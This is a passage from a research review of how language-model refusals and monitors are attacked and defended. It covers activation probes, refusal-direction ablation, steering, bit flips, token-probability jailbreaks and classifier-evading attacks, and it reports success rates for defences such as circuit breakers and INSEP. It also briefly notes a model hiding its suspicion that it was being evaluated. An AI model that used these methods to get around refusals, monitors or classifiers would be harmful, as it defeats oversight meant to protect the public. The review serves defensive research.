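Anthropic's 0.05% and Reflection's 5% are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts refused queries while Reflection counts whole sessions with at least one alarm. If a session contained 100 chunks and each had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 4.9% of harmless sessions would have at least one. The two monitors could therefore be equally precise despite the hundredfold difference between the figures.

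Anthropic used ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, whereas Reflection deliberately chose benign sessions that were hard to tell from misuse. The same probe at the same threshold flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic's 0.05% is a refusal rate rather than a false-alarm rate, because it also includes any harmful queries that the system was right to refuse.

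Finally, the 0.05% figure counts decisions made after a second check. Anthropic's probe alone flagged 5.5% of traffic for that check, which is closer to what Reflection measured, though the units still differ. Google reports a score that combines false alarms with missed attacks and penalises alarms on unrelated requests most heavily. A fair comparison would require running all three probes on the same conversations, but each works only with its own company's model.

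### Labels, model updates and live systems

False alarms can also be concentrated among certain users, which an average rate does not show. Anthropic's probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A system that refuses 0.05% of all queries may still frustrate biologists if many of those refusals are of their queries. Sending flagged exchanges to a text classifier should reduce this problem, at least where the classifier recognises the legitimate purpose.

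Probes also need labelled examples, and it is hard to say how many. Reflection's probe was still improving at a million chunks, while Anthropic used about a quarter of its available training data because adding more did not help. The probes' different designs may explain this. With 10,000 chunks, Reflection's probe did no better than one without a memory, and it outperformed that probe only with more data.

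Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give some reason to hope that probes can detect rare kinds of misuse. They trained probes on one to ten examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, and found that adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples usually helped. Having a language model write a few variations of the rare examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many variations made the probe worse. Their tasks were detecting spam and dishonest answers, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks, which attackers try to make unlike earlier examples.

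Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask the model a question about the text before probing its activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends this when the operator can spare the extra computation. When the operator can't, the paper found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did better than probes on raw activations.

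Updating a model can make its probe obsolete. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and the old model represents a harmful request as (4, 0), giving a score of 4. If the new model represents the same request as (0, 4), the probe gives it a score of 0, even though the model still encodes the same information. The operator therefore has to retrain the probe, or at least check it, after every update. A steering vector could also shift the probe's scores. A text classifier avoids this problem because it reads words instead of activations, though a new model may also write differently, which could affect the classifier.

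Installing the probe can introduce further weaknesses. Khatri explains that in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, a request can produce at least one more token after a probe signals that it should stop. Some models in vLLM also split the residual stream into two parts, so monitoring code that reads only one part gives the probe incorrect input. The operator must also decide whether a request should continue when the probe fails to respond in time. Anthropic found during its own testing that bugs in this kind of infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

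### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what its designers trained it to detect. Anthropic has developed a tool that describes activations in words, which might reveal problems nobody had thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which consists of two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

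A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain some information about the activation. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a convincing description could still be wrong. In tests, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated but did not say so.

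Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Anthropic's production monitors already draw on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His main concern is misbehaviour by the model, and a jailbreaker who tried to fool the monitor would make monitoring harder.

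### When the attacker can change the activations

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so an attacker who fully controls those activations also controls the score. Partial access usually gives less control, but the companies' tests do not show how well a probe would work against an attacker who has it. Anthropic's testers could only send prompts through its API, Google's test sets consisted of prompts, and Reflection used recorded sessions. The closest published evidence is *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), which found that attackers can defeat a monitor of a model's activations by optimising against it.

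An attacker who knows nothing about the probe may find it harder to evade. Korznikov's random vectors, which sometimes stopped a model from refusing, would barely change a linear probe's score at the layer where the attacker added them, although later layers could amplify the effect. The refusal signal in Vicuna-13B also stayed close to normal after Coalson's bit flips. A probe might catch both attacks, but this is untested.

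The operator of a steering service can also choose which layers the probe reads. A vector added at layer 20 has no direct effect on layer 10, because each layer receives its input from the layers before it. A probe at layer 10 would therefore read normal activations for the prompt and the steered model's output. However, early layers may carry less information about harm, and Anthropic's probe did worse with fewer layers. The operator also loses this option if customers can steer from the first layer onwards.

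A solution that needs more compute is to run the finished text through an unsteered copy of the model and probe that copy at every layer. The attacker could then influence the activations only through the text. A separate text classifier has the same advantage, but in a cascade like Anthropic's it receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so if tampering lowered the probe's score, the exchange would escape both checks.

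Sending a random sample of the remaining traffic to the text classifier would partly close that gap. With a 2% sample, if someone sent 200 harmful requests, the classifier would have about a 98% chance of checking at least one. This would help against an attacker who needs many attempts to find a working vector, but much less against one who already has a working vector and asks a single question.

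These measures work only if the operator controls the machine that runs the probe. If a phone protects only part of the model, its owner could switch off a probe stored in ordinary memory. Reflection's probe would fit easily inside the protected area, since its weights, about 350,000 of them, would take up less than a megabyte at 16 bits each. But it would still have to score whatever activations the owner's graphics processor sent it.

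## Training refusals to survive internal interference

Probes and filters work only while the operator controls the machine that runs them, but refusals trained into the weights are part of every copy of the model. Since 2024, researchers have tried to train refusals that survive interference with the model's internals, such as removal of the refusal direction. Others have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

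### Training against the worst change to the activations

In latent adversarial training, a developer disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at one layer. The first part, f, turns an input into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Training then solves

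min_θ Σ_i max_{δ_i} L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

Here x_i is a training prompt and y_i is the answer the developer wants, such as a refusal. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The vector δ_i is the change to the activations, ε limits its length, and θ is the model's weights. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still gives y_i despite that change.

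As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever one activation is above 0, and a harmful request sets it to 3. If ε is 2, the worst change lowers it to 1 and the model still refuses. If ε is 4, the worst change lowers it to −1 and the model answers. To prevent this, training must raise the activation for harmful requests above 4 or make refusal depend on something else as well.

Casper and colleagues trained models with altered activations to help them withstand unforeseen prompts and hidden triggers. They chose activations because failures are easier to provoke there than through text. Although the method looks like a defence against attackers with write access, they say explicitly that it was not meant as one. It usually did better than training on altered inputs, but in some configurations it made a language model respond more strongly to a trigger they had planted.

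*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) chooses δ_i to make a particular harmful answer as likely as possible, rather than only to make the refusal unlikely. On Llama-3-8B, this training lowered the success rate of attacks that write the opening of the answer from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of adversarial suffixes from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training without any disturbance lowered these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The full method lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. All the attacks in this comparison were text inputs, although designing some of them required gradients.

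In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested the original, untargeted method against an attacker who can change activations. They ablated the refusal direction at every layer of three versions of Llama-2-7B. The ordinary version still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, and the version with latent adversarial training refused 16.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the training may not have made the model weaker, but it didn't help. A third version, trained with perturbations to the input embeddings instead, refused 38.1%.

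Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The top two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, compared with about 54% in the ordinary model. Removing the direction computed from the adversarially trained model also suppressed refusal most effectively in all three versions.

### Circuit breakers

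Refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal. If an attacker gets past that opening, the model can still produce the harmful content. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Their training adjusts a small set of added weights using two losses:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text

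L_retain = ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text

Here h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new model's activation for the same text. The first loss pushes h′ until it is perpendicular to h, so later layers lose the information they would use to continue a harmful answer. For example, if h is (3, 4), the loss is zero when h′ is (4, −3). The second loss keeps activations on harmless text unchanged. A model with circuit breakers may therefore produce nonsense when it starts a harmful answer, instead of politely refusing.

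Zou and colleagues tested this defence against prompts, against attacks on the input embeddings, and against an attacker who adds or subtracts refusal vectors inside the model. The success rate of the last attack, which needs write access, fell from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 73.7% to 6.2% on a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. General test scores dropped by less than 1%. Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

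A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack from the original tests with better optimisation. Its success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. It reached 100% on both when they allowed 20 replies per request and counted any harmful one as a success. These results show that an attacker with gradients and control of the input embeddings could get around circuit breakers. They don't show that the defence was useless, because the attack also succeeded every time against several models without it. Schwinn and Geisler consider this kind of attack unrealistic for closed models and mainly relevant to open ones.

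This training may also harm the model more than the first tests suggested. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that circuit breakers garbled 77% of Llama-3's replies and 22% of Mistral's to harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The same Llama-3 model scored only slightly lower on a general conversation test. A developer could easily miss this damage, because a garbled reply doesn't count as a refusal and general benchmarks contain few such requests.

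### Longer refusals with reasons

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) designed a defence specifically against removal of the refusal direction. They thought refusals were easy to remove because they were short and nearly identical. If every refusal starts with the same few words, a single signal at the end of the prompt is enough to trigger a refusal, and attackers look for the direction there.

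They therefore trained models on refusals in three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and an ethical reason for it. To write such an answer, the model has to keep track of the topic, the decision to decline and the reason for it over several sentences. This might tie refusal to more directions in the activations. The decision may also come later in the answer, after the point where the attacker measured the direction.

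The training set contained 4,289 harmful requests with extended refusals and 5,711 harmless requests with normal answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused before and after the attacker removed its refusal direction from the weights:

| Model | Ordinary version | Extended-refusal version | MMLU score of extended-refusal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
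| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

The training lowered MMLU scores by about one point before the attack. Removing the refusal direction then damaged two of the three trained models more than it damaged an ordinary model, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. In the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the direction brought the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts 38% closer together, compared with only 13% in the version that received the training.

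These are large improvements, but the experiment doesn't show that the length of the refusals caused them. The ordinary models received no extra training, so a fairer comparison would use models trained on the same requests with short refusals. Some of the apparent refusals may also have been nonsense, since only 89% of the attacked Llama model's replies were coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues removed one direction at a time, and an attacker who removes several might do better. The researchers also did not report how often the treated models refused harmless requests.

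### Moving away from other models' activations

*AnchorRep* changes how a model represents harmful requests, as circuit breakers do, but it aims to stop adversarial prompts from transferring between models. Attackers often design a prompt on an open model and use it on another that they can reach only through prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues found that within a family of models, such prompts transferred more often between models with similar activations. They therefore trained each model to represent harmful prompts differently from a fixed reference model, which they call the anchor.

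Activations from different models may have different dimensions, so subtracting one from the other is not possible. The method instead makes a table for each model showing how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts. If K₁ and K₂ are these tables after centring, the similarity between the models is

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

This is a cosine similarity between the two tables. It is near 1 when the models group the prompts the same way and near 0 when their groupings are unrelated. Training lowers this similarity while other losses keep harmless answers close to the original model's.

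The main test used 2,000 adversarial prompts designed on 20 models. The defence cut their success rate against Mistral from 36% to about 1%, and kept it at or below about 1% on four other models. None of the tested harmless requests produced garbled output. The refusal rate for harmless requests changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. Some models answered harmful requests with fluent but useless content, such as invented devices, and human reviewers did not count these replies as successful attacks.

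Wertheizer and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers with full access to the model. Success rates fell in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack, but attacks on the input embeddings still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. They did not test steering or ablation. One of their losses pulls harmful activations towards a fixed refusal direction, which could make that direction easier to find and remove. Representation repulsion is promising against attack prompts transferred from other models, but there is little reason yet to rely on it against attackers who can change activations.

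### Making the refusal direction harder to find

Three other defences from 2026 deal directly with ablation. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) proposed abliteration-resistant tuning in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. This method applies ablation during training so that the model learns to refuse despite it. They report that it reduced the success of ablation, of prewritten answer openings and of the two combined by 10% to 20%.

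Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that random substitute signals replace the usual refusal signal, then corrects the parts of the model that read it. After ablation, refusal scores were 2.16 points higher than an unprotected model's on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher on Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma, however, the rate of harmful output stayed close to the unprotected model's, and the edit did more damage to the model's usefulness.

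The newest of the three is INSEP, from a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction an attacker would compute. If p is an activation's component along that direction, their training lowers

d = (mean p on harmful − mean p on harmless)² / (variance on harmful + variance on harmless)

In the earlier toy example, these averages were 6.4 and 1.4. If both variances are 1, d is 25/2 = 12.5. Moving the harmful average to 2.4 lowers d to 0.5. Halving every activation would not change d, because the numerator and denominator would both fall to a quarter of their original values. The model therefore cannot improve its score just by making its activations smaller.

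The overlap alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so the training also rewards the model for repeating its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. Each training step selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate and recomputes the direction, much as an attacker would after seeing the new model. Refusal then has to depend on something other than the component the attacker removes.

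Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The attackers held all the weights. These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with harm scored from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Harm after ablation | Harm after automated search for the best edit | Harm with a prewritten opening | Coherent replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
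| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% | 5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 99% | 5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 87% | 8% |
| Abliteration-resistant tuning | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% | 6% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% | 33% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% | 6% |

Refusal aliases scored very well on harm, but nearly half of that model's replies were incoherent. Circuit breakers gave no protection against ablation on this model, though they did much better on some others. The team tested each published defence at its default settings. When it searched for better settings, circuit breakers improved from 0.46 to 0.76 on a combined score for safety and usefulness, which runs from 0 to 1. INSEP scored 0.86 at its defaults, so part of its lead over circuit breakers comes from the choice of settings.

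Averaged over all eight models, INSEP scored 0.80 on this measure, compared with 0.56 for circuit breakers and 0.47 for unprotected models. Its advantage varied by model and was small on Mistral, where it scored 0.63 and abliteration-resistant tuning scored 0.61.

This is the strongest published evidence for a defence against ablation, but INSEP's designers ran the comparison themselves. Most of their attacks computed the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts. They report that the defence also held against an attacker with entirely separate prompts, but they did not test an attacker who uses gradients to search the protected model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models, or one who fine-tunes the protected model on harmful answers. None of the five attacks added steering vectors.

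INSEP could also interfere with an operator's own probes, because the training is designed to reduce one of the differences those probes could use. A retrained probe might be able to use other differences.

### Resisting further training

An attacker who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful answers. Tamper-resistant training tries to make that slow or self-defeating. One method, TAR, simulates such attacks while the developer is still training the model:

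min_θ E_attack[L(attack(θ))] + λ L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after a short round of harmful fine-tuning. L measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and E averages over different simulated attacks. The second term, weighted by λ, preserves normal abilities. Training thus aims for weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

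Another method, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else.

Ablation avoids both defences because it doesn't train the model at all. Kuo and colleagues tried it on protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, before and after ablation:

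| Requests | Ordinary model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

These figures favour the attacker, since a request counted as broken if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. With only ten versions, chosen in advance using other requests, SEAM still failed on 70% to 96% of requests. TAR held up better, but it is unclear how much better. A second set of results gives TAR's rate on HarmBench as 77% instead of 33%, for what the paper describes as the same full search.

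The protection against fine-tuning also tends to be short-lived. In their review of safeguards for open-weight models, Casper and colleagues say that designers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred training steps (updates of the weights). Methods that lasted longer usually removed much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

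### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Every defence discussed so far leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to stop attackers from extracting it. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning it at all. Steering, ablation and bit flips change how a model uses what it has learned, so they can't supply a laboratory procedure that it never learned. A filtered model with its refusals removed may try to answer, but it will have to guess.

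*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data that covered biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Their main filter selected documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as names of pathogens, and a small classifier then decided which of those documents to remove. This filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, about 8% of the main training set.

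The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. Against attackers who had all the weights, they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. The models had no chat training and didn't refuse anything, so over-refusal was not an issue.

Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of ten thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text might be harder than paying for the computation, but they say it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

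Filtering also seems to work better for some dangers than others. According to the same review, it can durably keep a model from learning a whole area of science, but it does much less to reduce tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Writing a threatening letter takes no specialist knowledge, so there is no separate body of text to remove. In computer security, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

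*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks on viral proteins but not on other proteins. The effect tended to grow with model size, up to 3 billion weights. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model against unwanted knowledge while it learned everything else, with medicine as a harmless test case. Their 1-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a filtered one to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

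*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the idea that slow fine-tuning proves knowledge is missing. Different weights can give a model the same answers. For example, if a model multiplies two weights, 2 × 3 gives the same result as 20 × 0.3, but a small step of ordinary gradient training changes the second product about 30 times as much.

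They applied a rewriting of this kind to the *Deep Ignorance* models and fine-tuned them on biology questions. After 293 steps, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly. The rewritten version answered 69.3% correctly, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rewriting the unfiltered model in the opposite way made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous text.

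The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe on the grounds that it is slow to fine-tune. It is weaker evidence for the claim that filtering achieves nothing. The experiment used three runs per model and far less training than the original study. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% compared with 60%), though this gap is uncertain because the results varied between runs.

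The rewriting doesn't help an attacker who can only change activations, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged until somebody trains it. A customer of a steering service would still have a model that lacks the knowledge. That customer could, however, paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. Circuit breakers helped against supplied documents, but no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who combined them with fine-tuning.

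It is still unclear how useful such a model would be to someone with a search engine. Human experts find better answers online than beginners do. Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones.

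## How inside attacks compare with prompt-only jailbreaks

Most people who want to jailbreak a model can only send it text. Attackers who can reach its internals have an advantage, but its size depends on the measure. An operator would want to compare attacks by the access and effort they need, how often they work, how much ability the jailbroken model loses, and whether anyone would notice.

### An early comparison on the same requests

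Arditi and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons in 2024. They removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models, sent each model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier, and listed the success rates beside those of other attacks:

| Model | No jailbreak | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | Suffix search for each request | PAIR |
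|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not given | 54.5% |

In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, so the attack needs only black-box access. Suffix search also produces text, but it uses gradients, which require the weights of the target or a similar model. PAIR is therefore the fairer example of a prompt-only attack. With the default system prompt, removing the refusal direction did much better than PAIR on the Qwen models and the smallest Llama-2 model, but worse on the two larger Llama-2 models.

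Suffix search beat the inside attack, which edits the model's weights, on all three Llama-2 models and tied with it on Qwen 7B, where the difference was smaller than one request. However, suffix search must be run again for each request, while a single edit applies to every request. When the search had to find one suffix for many requests, its success rate on Llama-2 7B was 20.0%, slightly below the edit's 22.6%.

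These models are old, and most operators now use other defences as well. The comparison is still useful because every attack was tested on the same requests.

### When the attacker cannot remove the system prompt

The edited Llama-2 7B answered 127 of the 159 requests without a system prompt but only 36 with the default one. For the 70B version, the number fell from 100 to 7. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The model may not need the refusal direction to follow that instruction, since an edited Llama-3 could still write a refusal when asked to.

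Someone who runs Llama-2 7B on their own computer can delete the system prompt, so 79.9% is the relevant figure for them. Many people with partial access can't delete it. A co-tenant who flips bits in a company's model still has to ask questions through the company's interface, as does someone who has persuaded the company to install a poisoned steering vector. If the company adds its own system prompt to every conversation, 22.6% is the more relevant figure. Customers of a steering service may be able to write their own system prompt, depending on what the operator allows.

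A strict system prompt is easy to add, but it doesn't work on every model. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the attack success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% on Qwen 14B. Across the 12 different prompts they tried, the success rate on Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, so the wording mattered a great deal. On Qwen 7B, it averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. An operator would have to test its own prompt on its own model with the refusal direction removed.

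### Whether success from inside predicts success through the prompt

If the two kinds of attack exploit the same weaknesses, a developer could use inside attacks to estimate how well a model will resist prompts that nobody has written yet. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites some theoretical support for this, an argument by Heyman and Vandeputte that prompting is itself a form of activation steering. But steering may produce activations that no prompt could, so a model that fails against inside attacks might still be safe from prompt-only jailbreaks.

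The best evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who tested attacks on 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology. Fine-tuning nearly always worked at least as well as prompts, and often much better. One model, trained with the method behind circuit breakers, scored 26% on a multiple-choice biology test before any attack, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised its score to 28%, while the best attack on its internals raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

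Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious upper estimate of what prompts might achieve, but it doesn't predict which models prompts will break. The success of prompts correlated more closely with the success of attacks on activations and of two cruder changes to the weights, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. When Che's team used four other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work, allowing inside attacks among the four raised the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%.

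The improvement is useful but modest, because prompt attacks already predicted each other well, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. The relationship was also weaker for the private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success, but the link with attacks on activations was no longer clear. Success on one biology test also only weakly predicted success on a different one.

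The evidence is weaker for refusals. Across the team's nine models, inside attacks showed no reliable correlation with the team's own prompt attacks, but they did correlate well with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by Haize Labs. With so few models, a few unusual ones could produce or hide a correlation. A developer can reasonably treat a successful inside attack as a warning, but would still have to test prompts separately.

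### Attacks that need only token probabilities

Some commercial interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These probabilities reveal more about the model than an ordinary chat window does, but much less than its activations do. *JULI* (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025) showed that they can be enough for a jailbreak.

When a model refuses, words from the harmful answer are often still among its likely next tokens, though not ranked first. Wang's team took 100 harmful answers and checked where each token ranked in the model's predictions at that point. For several models, more than 85% of the tokens were in the top five. Their attack uses a small network to adjust the model's token probabilities and choose a different token, mainly at a few critical points such as the start of a sentence. The small network has little harmful knowledge of its own, and it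 produced gibberish without the target model's probabilities.

The results on Llama-3-8B show how much each level of access contributes. The team scored answers for how informative and harmful they were:

| What the attacker can use | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt only, plain request | 0.39 |
| Prompt only, scrambled request | 0.87 |
| Top five token probabilities | 2.21 |
| All token probabilities | 3.05 |
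| All token probabilities and some of the weights | 3.44 |

Seeing five of the model's output probabilities helped attackers more than disguising the prompt did. Seeing the rest of the probabilities provided most of the remaining benefit, and access to the weights added little.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, the attack scored 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 2.52 for the scrambled prompt. The 4.19 is an average score, not a success rate, and it is probably inflated, because the team found that this kind of scoring often gives a model credit for merely agreeing to help. On the stricter score used in the table, the attack reached 3.19 and the scrambled prompt 1.38. The attack did worse on the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 1.74. Wang and colleagues think this is because the attack can extract only information the target model has, though a comparison of two models is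 weak evidence.

Circuit breakers helped considerably. On a Llama-3-8B trained with them, the attack scored 2.35 with access to the weights but only 0.75 through a simulated commercial interface. A company could block this form of the attack more simply by not providing token probabilities or letting users write the start of the model's reply, since the attack depends on both.

### Effort and visibility

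Once an attacker has inside access, the attack can take little computing. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing the refusal direction from a 70-billion-weight model takes less than $5 of computing. Che and colleagues counted how often each of their attacks had to run the model. Suffix search took at least 5,120 runs, an attack on the activations took 600 runs and 600 gradient calculations, and fine-tuning took at most 16 of each. But one of their automated prompt attacks took only 630 runs and no gradient calculations, and a prompt written by hand needed neither. These counts leave out the work of getting access, which for Coalson and colleagues meant sharing a graphics card with the victim and finding usable faults in the card's memory.

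Prompt attacks require a lot of effort once the operator adds classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an automated attack on the systems that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. The attack took months to develop, then about 660,000 queries and $330 to run against Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's.

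A search that takes hundreds of thousands of queries is hard to hide. Many of the queries triggered the classifiers, and the OpenAI tests ran on accounts that the company had exempted from banning. An ordinary customer would probably have been banned long before finishing. But the finished attack worked on new questions, so someone who received it could use it without repeating the search. Davies and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately.

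The steering experiments mostly used models without classifiers, so it would be misleading to compare the few attempts a steering attack sometimes needs with those 660,000 queries. Much of the difference in effort comes from the defences rather than from access to the model's internals.

Inside attacks are easiest to hide when the attacker runs the model, because no one else sees the requests or answers. On a hosted model, they may be easier to spot than a good prompt attack. An attacker who has weakened the model's refusals can ask for what they want in plain words, so a classifier that reads the request or the answer sees undisguised text. A prompt attack that uses a cipher or a riddle also hides its meaning from the classifier.

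Disguise matters because refusals are often not the main obstacle on the best-protected services. Davies and colleagues got past the models' own refusals with a simple human-written jailbreak and spent the rest of their effort on the classifiers. A customer who removed the refusal direction from such a model would still face the harder task of evading the classifiers.

### What the jailbroken model can still do

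A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect in Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The model normally got 74.2% right. Under two jailbreaks that split a request into pieces and make the model disguise its answer, accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would give 25%, so the first jailbreak left the model with very little of its ability to answer these questions.

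Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, give a less reassuring picture. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They measured the loss as

loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

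By this measure, Claude Opus 4 lost 56% and 34% of its accuracy under the two earlier disguises. In the new tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with the most thinking time. One reason for the difference is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding.

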